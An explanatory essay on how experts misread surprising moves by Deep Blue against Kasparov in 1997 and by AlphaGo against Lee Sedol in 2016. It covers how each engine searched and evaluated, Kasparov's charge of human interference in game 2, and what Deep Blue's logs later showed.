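# How experts misread surprising machine moves, from Deep Blue in 1997 to AlphaGo's move 37

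## What should a reader know about chess, Go and the two machines?

In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. During the match Kasparov suggested that human players might have been making moves for the machine. The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that he thought only the world's top players could have found one of its moves in the second game, yet the machine had missed an "easy" draw at the end of that game. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, in Seoul. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators first took AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game for a mistake, and he calls the move decisive.

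So one expert saw a move too good for a machine, and others saw a move too poor for a strong player. Checking either verdict takes some idea of what a good move is, and of how these two engines arrived at theirs. (An engine is any program that plays or analyses chess or Go.)

### What makes a move good

Chess and Go are games of perfect information: both players see the whole board and there are no dice. In such a game every position has a fixed value, namely the result that follows if both sides play perfectly from there on. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo, define this value backwards from the end. A finished game is worth its result. Any other position *s* is worth the best that the player to move can get:

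v\*(s) = max over moves *a* of −v\*(f(s, a))

Here f(s, a) is the position after move *a*, and the minus sign is needed because what is good for one side is bad for the other.

By this definition, a good move keeps the value of the position, and no move can raise it. If ten different moves all keep a win, they are equally good, even if one is beautiful and another gives away material for no reason. The theory does not include brilliance, which describes how hard a move was to find.

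Nobody can compute v\* for a real chess or Go position. Silver and colleagues put chess at about 35 legal moves per position and 80 ply per game (a ply is one move by one side), and Go at about 250 moves and 150 ply. That makes about 10^123 possible lines in chess and 10^360 in Go. People therefore judge a move by an estimate of v\*, which comes from either an engine or strong players. Chess engines usually give their estimate in pawns or hundredths of a pawn, and modern Go engines give a chance of winning or a lead in points. The engine and the players can both be wrong about the same position.

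Observers of the two matches also confused three questions that need different evidence. Whether a move is sound depends on the position alone, and deeper analysis can answer that at least roughly. Whether it is surprising depends on what the observer expected. Who or what chose it is a historical question, and the best evidence is usually the log, the machine's record of the moves, scores and times of its search. Kasparov treated his surprise as evidence about who had chosen the move, and the commentators in Seoul treated theirs as evidence about whether move 37 was sound.

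Surprise is weak support for either step, because good players often surprise each other. Silver and colleagues trained a network on about 30 million positions from strong players' games, and its first guess at the next move was right only 57% of the time. However, a wrong first guess is a much milder surprise than the professionals felt at move 37.

A person may also have chosen a move that the machine played. Both sides knew that people had put chess knowledge into Deep Blue before the match, including prepared opening moves that it could play without any search. In the last game, Deep Blue sacrificed a knight on move 8. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* quotes Kasparov's later view that this move came from a database of such prepared moves. If so, a person did in a sense choose it, which the rules allowed. Kasparov's allegation about game 2 was different, because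 he alleged that someone had intervened during play.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue chose its moves by search. It generated the legal moves from the position on the board, then the replies to each, then the replies to those. It scored the positions at the ends of the branches and passed the scores back up the tree, assuming that each side would pick the move that was best for it.

A two-ply tree, with one move by each side, is enough to show the method. Suppose White can take a pawn with the queen or make a quiet bishop move, and Black has two replies to each. The scores are invented and given in pawns, from White's point of view.

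| White's move | After Black's reply 1 | After Black's reply 2 | Score passed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | +1.0 | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| Bishop moves | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. Taking the pawn is worth −8.0, because reply 2 then wins White's queen, worth about nine pawns, and White has gained only one. The bishop move is worth +0.3, so White plays it. The bishop move followed by reply 2 is the principal variation, the line of best play for both sides that the engine has found so far.

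An engine searching one ply would have stopped right after the capture, scored it at +1.0 and played it. The loss of the queen would have been beyond its search horizon, the depth at which its calculation stops. Engines usually search to one depth, then start again one ply deeper, and even in deeper searches the best move at one depth regularly turns out much worse at the next. Programmers say that such a move fails low, and the engine must then search again or choose another. To save work, once the bishop move has a guaranteed +0.3, the engine can reject the queen capture as soon as it finds the −8.0 reply, without examining the other replies.

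Deep Blue searched with 480 special-purpose chess chips. Their designer, Hsu (1999), wrote in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that each searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, or about a billion in total. The machine never came near that in play, presumably because it is hard to divide one search tree among so many chips, and it averaged 126 million in the match. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) gave 512 chips and roughly 200 million positions a second. IBM's own history, *Deep Blue*, still gives the 200 million figure, which is better read as a speed the machine could reach than as its average.

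In three minutes, about its normal time for a move, Deep Blue could search every line to an average depth of 12.2 ply, or about six moves by each side. It could take longer when its preferred move ran into trouble. It also searched further along forcing lines, where checks, captures or threats leave a player few real choices. The depth of its search therefore varied from line to line, even within a single position. It might search a long series of forced exchanges to the end, but not a quiet plan of the same length.

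Deep Blue scored the position at the end of each branch using a hand-built evaluation with about 8,000 features, such as the placing of a rook or the safety of a king. Schaeffer and Plaat note that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked full-time since August 1996 on testing and developing the machine's chess knowledge. That knowledge matters for any argument about what a computer could "understand" in 1997. A machine that searches 12 ply and counts only material will grab pawns, but if its arithmetic also gives weight to open lines and weak squares, it may turn a pawn down.

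### How AlphaGo chose a move

The same approach had failed in Go. Go has about seven times as many moves to consider at each turn as chess, and nobody had written a good evaluation by hand. AlphaGo replaced the handwritten parts with neural networks, which learn from examples. Silver and colleagues describe the version that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. The version that played Lee Sedol five months later had the same general design, with larger networks and more training.

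AlphaGo's policy network gives each possible move a probability before any search. It learned from human games to predict what a strong player would do, so a low probability means roughly that people don't play that move in that position. DeepMind then improved a copy of this network by having it play earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the game ended. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games, but the original worked better inside the finished program. Silver and colleagues suppose this is because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, while the improved copy concentrates on a single move.

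The improved copy had another use. DeepMind had it play out some 30 million games against itself and took one position from each, with the game's result. From these pairs the value network learned to estimate the chance of winning from a position. (For the Lee Sedol version, the training games came from fast self-play by the whole program.)

Tree search joined the two networks. AlphaGo ran thousands of simulations from the current position, each of them a walk down the tree. At each step of the walk it took the move with the highest total of two numbers:

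Q + 5 × P × √(simulations so far) / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that included the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and 5 is a constant that DeepMind set. When the walk reached a new position, AlphaGo scored it half by the value network and half by a rollout, a very fast game played out to the end by a cruder policy. It then updated the averages for the moves that had led there. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

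The formula explains how a program trained on human games can play a move that humans don't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a natural move has P = 0.4 and a steady Q of 0.10, which is a 55% chance of winning. An odd move has P = 0.001 and a Q of zero because the search has not yet tried it. After 400 simulations, 300 of them on the natural move, the totals are about 0.23 for the natural move and 0.10 for the odd one, so the search doesn't try the odd move. By 2,500 simulations, with 2,000 on the natural move, the natural move's total has fallen to 0.15, while an untried odd move would have 0.25, so the search must have tried it by then. If that trial gives a value of −0.2, the search won't try the odd move again for a long time. If it gives +0.3 and the value stays there, the search keeps returning to the odd move, both bonuses shrink towards zero, and AlphaGo plays it.

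Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that move 37 must have had a very high value to outweigh the very low probability that a human would play it. Since the rollouts imitated human play, the high value probably came from self-play. Bailey inferred this from the published design, without access to AlphaGo's log. Bailey also points out that nothing in that design guarantees that the program examines every legal move, so it could miss a good move that a human would be very unlikely to play.

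AlphaGo evaluated each position slowly. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, a report on the Seoul games, gives Hassabis's figure of 10,000 positions a second, less than a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

The most important thing to know when judging AlphaGo's moves is that its training rewarded a win by half a point exactly as much as a win by fifty. Chalkdust, a mathematics magazine, quotes a 2016 comment in *Nature* that the program sometimes gives up material because it maximises its chance of winning, whereas human players tend to maximise territory. Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues (2022) write that AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, may likewise play moves that lose points because all winning final positions are equivalent for it. Such a slack move gains less than another available move but may still keep a won game won, in which case it is not an error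 by the definition of v\*.

A professional who judges by counting points will see it as one, and will also tend to think the game is closer than it is. A March 2016 commentary from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, suggested that this had happened in Seoul, where experts who saw the first two games swing late towards AlphaGo may have missed a slow, steady decline in Lee's chances. This was a guess at the time, since no stronger engine was available to check it.

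### How to read the moves

Chess players name a square by its file, a to h from White's left, and its rank, 1 to 8 from White's side. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight; a pawn has no letter. An "x" marks a capture and a "+" a check. For example, 41.Ra8+ means that on White's 41st move a rook went to a8 and gave check. The three dots in 36...axb5 mark a move by Black, in which the pawn on the a-file captured on b5. Where two rooks could reach the same square, an extra character shows which one moved, so in 31.R3a2 it was the rook on the third rank. A perpetual check is an endless series of checks that the other side cannot escape, so even a player who is far behind can use it to force a draw.

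In Go, players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, with Black going first. Stones never move, but a player who fills the last empty point next to enemy stones removes them from the board. Under Chinese rules, each side scores its stones on the board plus its territory, which is the empty points those stones surround. White receives extra points, called komi, for going second. Influence is the effect that stones have on the area around them. Baker and Fan (2017) stress in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that no one can measure it exactly, which makes it easy for experts to disagree about it.

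Go players count lines inwards from the nearest edge, and they have inherited a lot of theory about how high above the edge to play. Baker and Fan cite a saying that the fourth line brings influence, the third brings territory, and the second brings only defeat. They then show a game in which AlphaGo put six stones along the second line for only four points of territory and went on to gain a winning advantage. Move 37 was a shoulder hit on the right-hand side of the board. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. Go diagrams letter the columns A to T, leaving out I, and number the rows from the bottom, so S8 is on the second line from the right.

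By coincidence, the move that most troubled Kasparov, 37.Be4, was also move 37 of a second game. Go players number every stone, but a chess move number covers one move by each side, so 37.Be4 was the 73rd individual move of its game.

### The two matches

The New York match ran from 3 to 11 May 1997, and the winner took $700,000 of the $1.1 million prize fund. Kasparov had beaten an earlier Deep Blue 4–2 in Philadelphia in 1996, and Schaeffer and Plaat recall that most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six again. He lost 3½–2½. IBM describes this as the first time a computer beat a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament time controls.

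*AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) lists the terms of the Seoul match: five games under Chinese rules, with a komi of 7.5 to prevent ties, and a $1 million prize. Each player had two hours per game, plus three 60-second countdown periods. All five games were played regardless of the score. AlphaGo won 4–1. Every game ended in resignation, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, so there are no final scores from which to calculate the winning margins.

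| Game | New York, 1997 | Seoul, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 May, Kasparov White: Kasparov won | 9 March, Lee Black: AlphaGo won |
| 2 | 4 May, Deep Blue White: Deep Blue won | 10 March, AlphaGo Black: AlphaGo won |
| 3 | 6 May, Kasparov White: draw | 12 March, Lee Black: AlphaGo won |
| 4 | 7 May, Deep Blue White: draw | 13 March, AlphaGo Black: Lee won |
| 5 | 10 May, Kasparov White: draw | 15 March, Lee Black: AlphaGo won |
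| 6 | 11 May, Deep Blue White: Deep Blue won | – |

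## Why did Kasparov suspect that a human had helped Deep Blue?

Kasparov lost the second game of the New York match, on 4 May 1997, without making an obvious mistake, even though he had got the kind of position he wanted. Players generally believed that engines were at their best when there were captures to calculate, and that they played aimlessly in quiet positions. The Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), an essay published two weeks after the match, explains that Kasparov had steered the game into a closed position for this reason.

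On move 35, Deep Blue, playing White, exchanged a bishop for a knight with 35.Bxd6 Bxd6. This diagram shows the resulting position, with White to move. Capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's.

```
8  r . r . q . k .
7  . . . . . . p .
6  p . . b . p . p
5  . p . P p P . .
4  P P p . . . . .
3  . . P . . . . P
2  R . B . . Q P .
1  R . . . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Material is level, but White stands better. Both white rooks are on the a-file, ready for when it opens, and Black's own pawn on e5 blocks his bishop's path to White's king.

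### The pawns that Deep Blue left alone

Black's pawns on a6 and b5 are weak, and White can attack them immediately with 36.Qb6. The English grandmaster John Nunn annotated the game in 1997, and Silver (2015) reprints his notes in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, an article on the chess site ChessBase. Nunn's main line is 36.Qb6 Rd8 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qxa6 e4. White's queen attacks the bishop on d6, so Black defends it with a rook. White takes the pawn on b5, Black's other rook attacks the queen, and the queen takes the pawn on a6.

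White is then two pawns up, which is often enough to win. But Black's e-pawn push has opened his bishop's diagonal towards White's king and freed the square e5 for his queen, while White's queen is far away on a6. The pawn can also advance to e3. Nunn thought this gave Black considerable counterplay, meaning threats that White would have to answer, and he judged 36.Qb6 to be wrong.

Deep Blue played 36.axb5 axb5 37.Be4 instead. The pawn exchange won no material, but it opened the a-file for White's rooks. Then 37.Be4, which Nunn called "a cruel move", put White's bishop on the square that Black's e-pawn needed. Black's only bishop moved on dark squares, so it could never attack the white bishop there. With the pawn stuck on e5, Black's bishop could not join an attack.

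Kasparov exchanged a pair of rooks with 37...Rxa2 38.Qxa2, and Nunn considered Black's position lost from there. Black had to keep the bishop on d6 to stop White's d-pawn, and could not also defend the pawn on b5. White did not need to hurry, because Black could do nothing in the meantime. Kasparov resigned eight moves later.

Grandmasters among the spectators had expected Deep Blue to play 36.Qb6 and had predicted the whole line up to 38...e4, according to The Independent's *Chess* column after the game. Nunn noted that most commercial programs, including Fritz and Hiarcs, also chose 36.Qb6, going for the material "without hesitation". He called Deep Blue's different choice remarkable and asked whether it came from the machine's very deep analysis or from some subtle programming.

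Other experts were just as surprised that week. Susan Polgar, the women's world champion, compared the machine's play to that of Anatoly Karpov, Kasparov's rival and a master of slow positional pressure. "We all thought computers couldn't do that," she told the New York Times, in a report that Afflictor's blog post *The Computer Has Caused Garry To Act In Strange Ways* reprints. Kasparov differed from these experts in the conclusion he drew from his surprise.

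Not everyone thought the quiet moves were special. A second column, The Independent's *CHESS*, held that White also had a big advantage after 36.Qb6, or after exchanging pawns first and playing Qb6 a move later. Analysis with 2015 engines largely supports this for move 36, since White can follow 36.Qb6 with Be4 to stop the counterplay. Qb6 was therefore probably less risky than Nunn believed.

### Move 36 or move 37?

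White could have played Qb6 at two different moments, and later accounts often confuse them. Silver's article about the "cheating move" discusses 36.axb5. In the documentary *The Man vs. The Machine*, Friedel (2014), Kasparov's computer adviser at the match, also links Kasparov's suspicions to the 36th move. But when Kasparov named a move himself, he named 37.Be4. He did so after game 3, after game 6, in August 1997 and in an interview decades later, which is good evidence that this was the move he had in mind.

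Kasparov's description of the move fits move 36 better. He always said the machine had turned down pawns, and the two pawns in Nunn's line were available at move 36. By move 37, the pawn on a6 was gone. The queen could still go to b6 and attack the pawn on b5, but Robert Hyatt argues in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a discussion on a computer-chess forum, that this would not have won even one pawn.

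The sources also disagree about when Deep Blue paused. Schaeffer and Plaat report that it took roughly 15 minutes over 37.Be4. Michael Khodarkovsky, who was on Kasparov's team, and Shamkovich write in *A new era* that it took 15 minutes before playing 35.Bxd6. The log, as Hyatt reproduces it, shows 199 seconds for move 37, close to the normal three minutes, so if there was a long pause, it probably came before another move.

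Deep Blue ran a separate search for every move, so anyone checking Kasparov's suspicion of human help who can explain why it preferred 37.Be4 to 37.Qb6 still has to explain 36.axb5.

### How the charge grew

Kasparov's team became suspicious on the evening of the game. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich describe how the team fed positions into its own computers to see whether they would choose the same moves. The team was troubled by the long think and by the contrast with game 1, in which Deep Blue had played the materialistic, short-sighted chess they expected. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich admit the team had "nothing solid to go on". The team also considered an innocent explanation, that IBM had hidden the machine's new abilities in game 1.

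The next day Kasparov learned that he had resigned a game he could have drawn by perpetual check. Hartston (1997), in *Kasparov gets the blues in half-time draw*, quoted him as saying, "It played so brilliantly I didn't think to check it."

Kasparov first spoke in public about human help after game 3, on 6 May. In *Brave New Chess World*, written that month, Chabris records that someone asked Kasparov whether he suspected human intervention at the critical moments. Kasparov replied that it reminded him of the goal Diego Maradona scored against England at the 1986 World Cup: "He said it was the hand of God." Maradona had punched the ball into the net and the referee had missed the handball, so everyone in the room could understand the answer, though Kasparov made no actual accusation. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's developers, was livid, according to Schaeffer and Plaat.

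After game 5, Kasparov praised Deep Blue and voiced suspicion on the same day. He told the audience that "sometimes the computer plays very human moves", and Reuters' *CHESS CHAMPION GARRY KASPAROV ACCEPTS THIRD CONSECUTIVE DRAW* (1997) reports that he called the machine's grasp of positional factors an outstanding scientific achievement. Chabris reports that Kasparov also stayed behind in the playing room to protest, and demanded that the arbiter seal the logs so he could examine them after the match.

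The press conference after game 6, on 11 May, was more bitter. "It plays a move like Be4 but misses Qb6," Kasparov said, according to *1997 Rematch*, by the match commentator Yasser Seirawan. (Kasparov or Seirawan may have named the wrong second move, since Kasparov usually complained about the missed draw, which began with a different queen move, 45...Qe3.) Reporters asked Kasparov whether IBM had cheated. In Seirawan's account, he answered that many things had been beyond his understanding and that other machines should be tested to see if they gave the same answers. *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*, the New York Times report (Weber, 1997), quotes a different reply, "I have no idea what's happening behind the curtain." Kasparov added that it might have been an outstanding accomplishment by the computer. IBM's team denied any wrongdoing. The American grandmaster Patrick Wolff told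 Weber that Kasparov was terrified of losing an honest competition and had given himself an excuse.

Two weeks after the match, Kasparov wrote in *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, an article for *Time*, that the machine had refused a decisive short-term advantage, "showing a very human sense of danger". He thought the moment might deserve a Nobel Prize, but he also called the game an enigma he had never solved and asked IBM to disclose how it had done it. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), published a week after the last game, quotes him as telling the New York Times more bluntly: "I have to imagine human interference, or I want to see an explanation."

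In June, Kasparov sent a letter to fans who had registered on his website. He wrote of moves "which a normal computer would never make" and said he wanted a panel of people to supervise any rematch (quoted in Coleman, 1997, *A LETTER FROM GARY KASPAROV*). The Croatian news agency Hina (1997) reported that at a two-hour press conference in August, he openly called the match a fraud and said that the grandmasters Miguel Illescas, Joel Benjamin, Nick de Firmian and John Fedorowicz had interfered. All four had worked for IBM. He said the crucial move was bishop to e4.

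### Kasparov's case

Kasparov's argument was better than his presentation of it. He had a good idea of how engines played, having beaten Deep Blue's predecessors in 1989 and 1996 and prepared with Fritz. In his experience, an engine that could win pawns did so unless its search found a concrete line in which it lost more than it gained.

Kasparov explained the point most clearly decades later, to the chess journalist Peter Doggers, in *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*. He recalled asking why the machine had not taken the pawns and being told that it was too dangerous. "Too dangerous is a human evaluation!" he told Doggers. He reasoned that an engine works with numbers, so if Qb6 won three pawns and the machine rated Be4 at only about half a pawn, it must have found a line that gave Black play worth about two and a half pawns. He wanted to see that line, and he says that IBM never showed it to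 him. It was a fair request, although in the log for move 37 that Hyatt reproduces, the score for Qb6 is never more than about half a pawn.

Then there was the draw. "How can the same machine that basically avoided this, miss the perpetual?" he asked Doggers.

Kasparov's two complaints together make a dilemma, though he never put it quite this way. If Deep Blue left the pawns alone because it had calculated far enough to see the danger, it should have seen a perpetual check too, since checks are the easiest thing for an engine to calculate. If it instead judged the position by its general features, as a grandmaster would, then it had a positional sense that no other known program possessed. Neither explanation sounded to him like a normal engine, but everything he had seen would make sense if a grandmaster had chosen move 37 and the machine had been left alone at move 45.

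### Where the inference fails

Deep Blue searched forcing lines much further than quiet ones, so it could see far in one line without seeing equally far in another. The first half of the dilemma assumes otherwise. Chabris notes that the drawing line included several quiet moves, although it ended in a series of checks. Schaeffer and Plaat say that the reasons for 37.Be4 lay within the search horizon and that the draw lay a few ply beyond it. They add that Kasparov had missed the "easy" draw himself. If the best player in the world could overlook the draw, the machine's missing it is weak evidence and can't show that somebody else chose the earlier moves.

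The same assumption had already lost Kasparov half a point. In the *Time* article he explains that he resigned because he trusted the machine's calculations and thought it would not miss a continuation that let him draw. When he found out that it had missed one, he still believed that the machine's calculation was uniformly reliable, and he suspected that a human had intervened.

Kasparov's suspicion rested partly on expectations about computer play that came from weaker programs. Friedel ran a rough test of those expectations using Fritz, a program about a thousand times less powerful than Deep Blue. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* reports that Fritz reproduced 80% of Deep Blue's moves in the match within a minute or so, and most of the rest when he let it run for six or eight hours. It never found a handful of them, perhaps 1%, even after he and Kasparov had given it substantial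 clues. Kasparov took such moves as a sign of human interference. Friedel concluded from the same results that there was something in Deep Blue's programming, and said he would like to have it for Fritz.

Friedel's conclusion was the more natural one because IBM had spent the year working on this kind of play. Benjamin had noticed in testing that Deep Blue always exchanged pawns too early when the exchange would open a file for a rook. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu, who designed the chip, says the team fixed this by adding a bonus for having rooks lined up on a file that the machine could open whenever it liked and the opponent couldn't. He connects the change directly with game 2, where both white rooks stood on the closed a-file from move 25 and Deep Blue opened it only at move 36, which looks like patience to a human opponent. The bonus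 doesn't explain 37.Be4, but it does show that play which seemed to need a grandmaster's help during the game could come from a grandmaster's work on the program some months earlier.

Kasparov had once accepted that a machine could find a humanlike move by calculation alone. His *Time* article describes a pawn sacrifice that the machine found this way in the first game of the 1996 match, and that a human would have played by human logic. In 1997, he treated a similar coincidence as grounds for suspicion.

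In game 6, Kasparov was again wrong about how an engine would play. He allowed the knight sacrifice on move 8 because, as he told Doggers, "I just believed it would never take on e6." Hsu says that in that position the commercial programs of the time took a pawn back, gave up their attack and lost. Deep Blue gave much more weight to the safety of its opponent's king, and kept attacking.

After game 3, Kasparov held that only the world's top players could have found 37.Be4. The four grandmasters he named in August as the supposed helpers were strong professionals, but none was in that group. To maintain the accusation, he had to accept that weaker players could have found the move, which undermined his original reason for suspecting it.

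### Why the suspicion was not absurd

None of this was easy for Kasparov to see, because he had no recent Deep Blue games to study, as a player normally would before a match. He told Doggers that he had insisted on access to its games, but the contract covered only games from official competitions, and Deep Blue had not played any. The 1996 match was out of date. Game 1 was a poor guide too, since the rules allowed IBM to change the program between games. Kasparov found even that hard to believe, because any such change normally needed weeks of testing. Nobody outside IBM knew how Deep Blue usually played, so it was very hard to judge whether a surprising move was beyond the program's ability.

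IBM also hosted the match it was competing in. Kasparov complained that the company was "at once a player, organizer, arbitrator and sponsor". He overstated this, since a committee of a computing association officiated, and he himself remembers that Ken Thompson, an eminent computer scientist and co-creator of an earlier chess machine, was there to watch the IBM team. But IBM controlled the building and the equipment, and it profited from winning. Its share price rose by more than four dollars after game 2.

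IBM had not been open about its helpers either. *Deep Blue wins in final game of match*, by Josh Fine, reports that on the day of game 6 the New York Times revealed that IBM had brought in extra grandmasters and had denied that they were helping. They worked on Deep Blue's openings, which the rules permitted. Still, Kasparov already suspected that there was a hidden grandmaster, and now he learned that there were several. After the match he half-joked that IBM might have others on the bench who were "too shy to show up". Fine also quotes Daniel Sleator, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, where the machine's development had begun, as saying that such secrecy was highly unusual for a research project.

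Kasparov also told Doggers that the machine crashed more than once during play and that the team then restarted it. He compared this to a player having a heart attack and another player taking over. He said that even an expert like Thompson could not check what happened during a restart. He also recalled at least two terminals, probably three, with only one in the playing hall. The restarts and extra terminals gave an opportunity for interference but don't show that any took place. His example of a crash is from a game 4, and a restart would support the charge of human help only if it had happened around moves 36 and 37 of game 2.

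Even Deep Blue's developers could not fully explain a given move. The Washington Examiner quotes Campbell as saying that one could "never know for sure exactly why it did what it did". Deep Blue's many processors exchanged results in a slightly different order each time, so it might choose a different move in the same position. After game 6, Kasparov proposed a test to see whether machines would repeat the moves. Deep Blue could have failed that test even if no human had helped it.

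The remaining evidence was Deep Blue's logs, which Kasparov compared to a doping test that an athlete has to pass before a record counts. During the match IBM agreed to seal the logs but did not promise to let him see them. It gave him the log of game 2 afterwards, but his spokesman said it lacked the information they needed. C.J. Tan, the head of IBM's team, announced on 11 May that the logs would soon be published in journals. In mid-August Kasparov was still complaining that he had not received the full record.

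## What evidence answered the charge against Deep Blue?

Kasparov suspected that in the game of 4 May 1997 a person had chosen 36.axb5 or 37.Be4 while Deep Blue's clock was running. The obvious test was to give Deep Blue the same positions again and see what it played. IBM never did this in public. It turned down a rematch, retired the machine and took it apart.

Even a rerun might not have settled the charge, because Deep Blue did not always choose the same move in the same position. If it had played 37.Be4 again, that would have answered Kasparov, but a different move would have proved little unless someone had repeated the run many times. Robert Hyatt, a chess programmer, was already explaining such non-reproducible results to sceptics in May 1998, in the replies to Keith Ian Price's *Deep Blue – Part II* (1998), a report of a talk by Hsu.

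The available evidence is less direct. It consists of the developers' description of the program, its logs, the accounts of people who were there, and the moves other engines choose in the same positions. All of it suggests that Deep Blue had no human help, though a determined sceptic can find a gap in each part.

### Why Deep Blue sometimes thought for so long

Schaeffer and Plaat believed that any chess programmer could explain the episode. By their account, Deep Blue initially ranked Qb6 first and changed its principal variation many times during a search of about 15 minutes. Then Qb6 failed low. The search showed that Qb6 won material but gave Kasparov a lot in return, while Be4 kept the gains without the concessions.

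Deep Blue's long think came from a rule in its program that Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002) call panic time in *Deep Blue*, their technical description of the machine. Deep Blue normally had three minutes for a move, with a longer limit for emergencies. When the normal time ran out, it played its best move unless that move's score had dropped by 15 points or more since the previous search depth (a pawn is worth 100 points). In that case, it kept searching until the score recovered, it found a better move or it reached the emergency limit.

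The log of game 4 seems to contain an example. *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014), a series that compares Deep Blue's logs with a later engine, reprints the entry for White's move 24. Deep Blue scored 24.b4 at +71 points at one search depth and +56 at the next, a drop of exactly 15. The log's timer ran to 709 seconds, compared with 159 for the move before. The move took just over nine minutes on the chess clock, presumably because the machine had begun searching while Kasparov was still thinking. Deep Blue still chose 24.b4, which Nunn called "a very ugly move", and this suggests that any help from a grandmaster during its long thinks did not always improve its play.

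This makes the long pause in game 2 much less suspicious than it seemed to Kasparov's team, but it doesn't settle which move the pause preceded. Price asked Hsu whether Deep Blue had gone into panic mode at move 35. Hsu said it apparently had, because it took so long, and that he had wondered why himself. He then said the machine had rejected Qb6 at the last minute in favour of axb5. That must refer to move 36, because at move 35 White's own bishop on c5 still blocked the queen's path to b6. In a computer-chess forum post, *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, Mader (2006) reads the log as showing that Deep Blue spent almost seven minutes on move 36, about twice as long as on move 37.

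Schaeffer and Plaat's explanation therefore fits move 36 better than 37.Be4, the move they applied it to. They may have linked the story to 37.Be4 because that move is more famous. The length of the pause is still puzzling, since Kasparov also remembers 14 minutes, about twice what Mader found in the log.

Deep Blue didn't need an exceptionally deep search to see the danger in taking the pawns. Nunn's line from 36.Qb6 to 38...e4 is only six ply long, so a normal search would go another six ply beyond Black's e-pawn push. Judging the resulting position correctly was harder and required a good evaluation function.

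Campbell, Hoane and Hsu describe the rook bonus, a part of that evaluation the team had added after Benjamin's testing, as critical in game 2. A rook got partial credit for standing behind one of its own pawns if that pawn could open the file by capturing something. White's pawn on a4 could capture on b5 for many moves, with two rooks lined up behind it, so Deep Blue already had some of the credit for an open file and could wait to capture.

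A sceptic could reply that the developers described this feature after the match and had an interest in being believed. Even an accurate description of the program can only show what Deep Blue was able to do.

### What became of the logs

The dispute over the logs outlasted the match. In *Kasparov Proves No Match for Computer*, the Washington Post's report on the last day, Chandrasekaran (1997) says that IBM agreed on 10 May, after game 5, to place a copy of them with a neutral party. The next evening, after winning the match, IBM said it would not release the logs to Kasparov or the public.

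IBM later gave Kasparov the log of game 2, the one he most wanted. In a 2015 reader comment under Silver's article on the "cheating move", Benjamin, who had trained the machine, insisted that Kasparov had seen the logs immediately after the match. Benjamin said that he too had received copies in 1997. By May 1998, at least one outside programmer, Amir Ban, had studied printouts, and Hsu had disputed his reading of them.

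According to Mader, IBM published the logs on its website roughly three years after dismantling Deep Blue. Mader found the delay odd because Kasparov had been complaining all that time. Benjamin explained that IBM had finished with chess and thought only "a bunch of conspiracy theorists" cared, and he asked why the company should "have to prove a negative."

IBM's slowness in releasing the logs did not help its reputation, and it is hard to defend because a world champion had publicly asked for them. But a company that has won and wants to move on may behave just like one with something to hide. The delay also helped a false story survive. In 2015, when the logs were on IBM's website, one of the readers arguing with Benjamin was sure that IBM had destroyed them right after the match.

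### What the logs record

For each depth, the log gives the best move so far, its score, the seconds elapsed and the line that Deep Blue expected. The entry for another move that Kasparov suspected is a good one to learn from. In game 5 Deep Blue, playing Black, advanced a pawn at the edge of the board with 11...h5. Nunn thought it a surprising move for a computer, but a good one, based on quite a sophisticated idea. Kasparov was outraged and took it as evidence of human help. Silver (2015), in *Komodo 8*, the next part of the series, prints the entry, which comes to this, with scores in pawns from Deep Blue's side:

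| Depth | Best move so far | Score | Seconds elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11...h5 | +0.18 | 1 |
| 8 | Castling | 0.00 | 11 |
| 9 | Castling | −0.03 | 39 |
| 10 | 11...h5 | −0.05 | 151 |
| 11 (unfinished) | 11...h5 | −0.05 | 178 |

At depth 10, the score for castling fell to −0.15, and 11...h5 moved ahead at −0.05. The move that looked like a flash of insight was therefore ahead by only a tenth of a pawn, shortly before the time ran out. The machine had also ranked it first at depth 7, after one second.

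The log of game 2 seems to show a similar late switch at move 36. Ban, a co-author of the chess program Junior, apparently concluded from the printout that Deep Blue had considered 36.axb5 for less than a second before playing it, which would make the move look as though it had come from nowhere. Hsu told Price that this was ridiculous and that Ban did not know how to read the output. He said Deep Blue had been examining axb5 alongside Qb6 all the time, but axb5 did not reach the top of the list until the machine rejected Qb6.

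Hsu's reply makes sense, because an engine stops examining a move once it has shown that the move is no better than the current best move, and never calculates its exact score. A log that lists only the best move so far therefore omits the runner-up. If the best move then fails low, meaning that its score drops below the expected range, the runner-up suddenly appears at the top of the log, even if the machine has already spent minutes on it.

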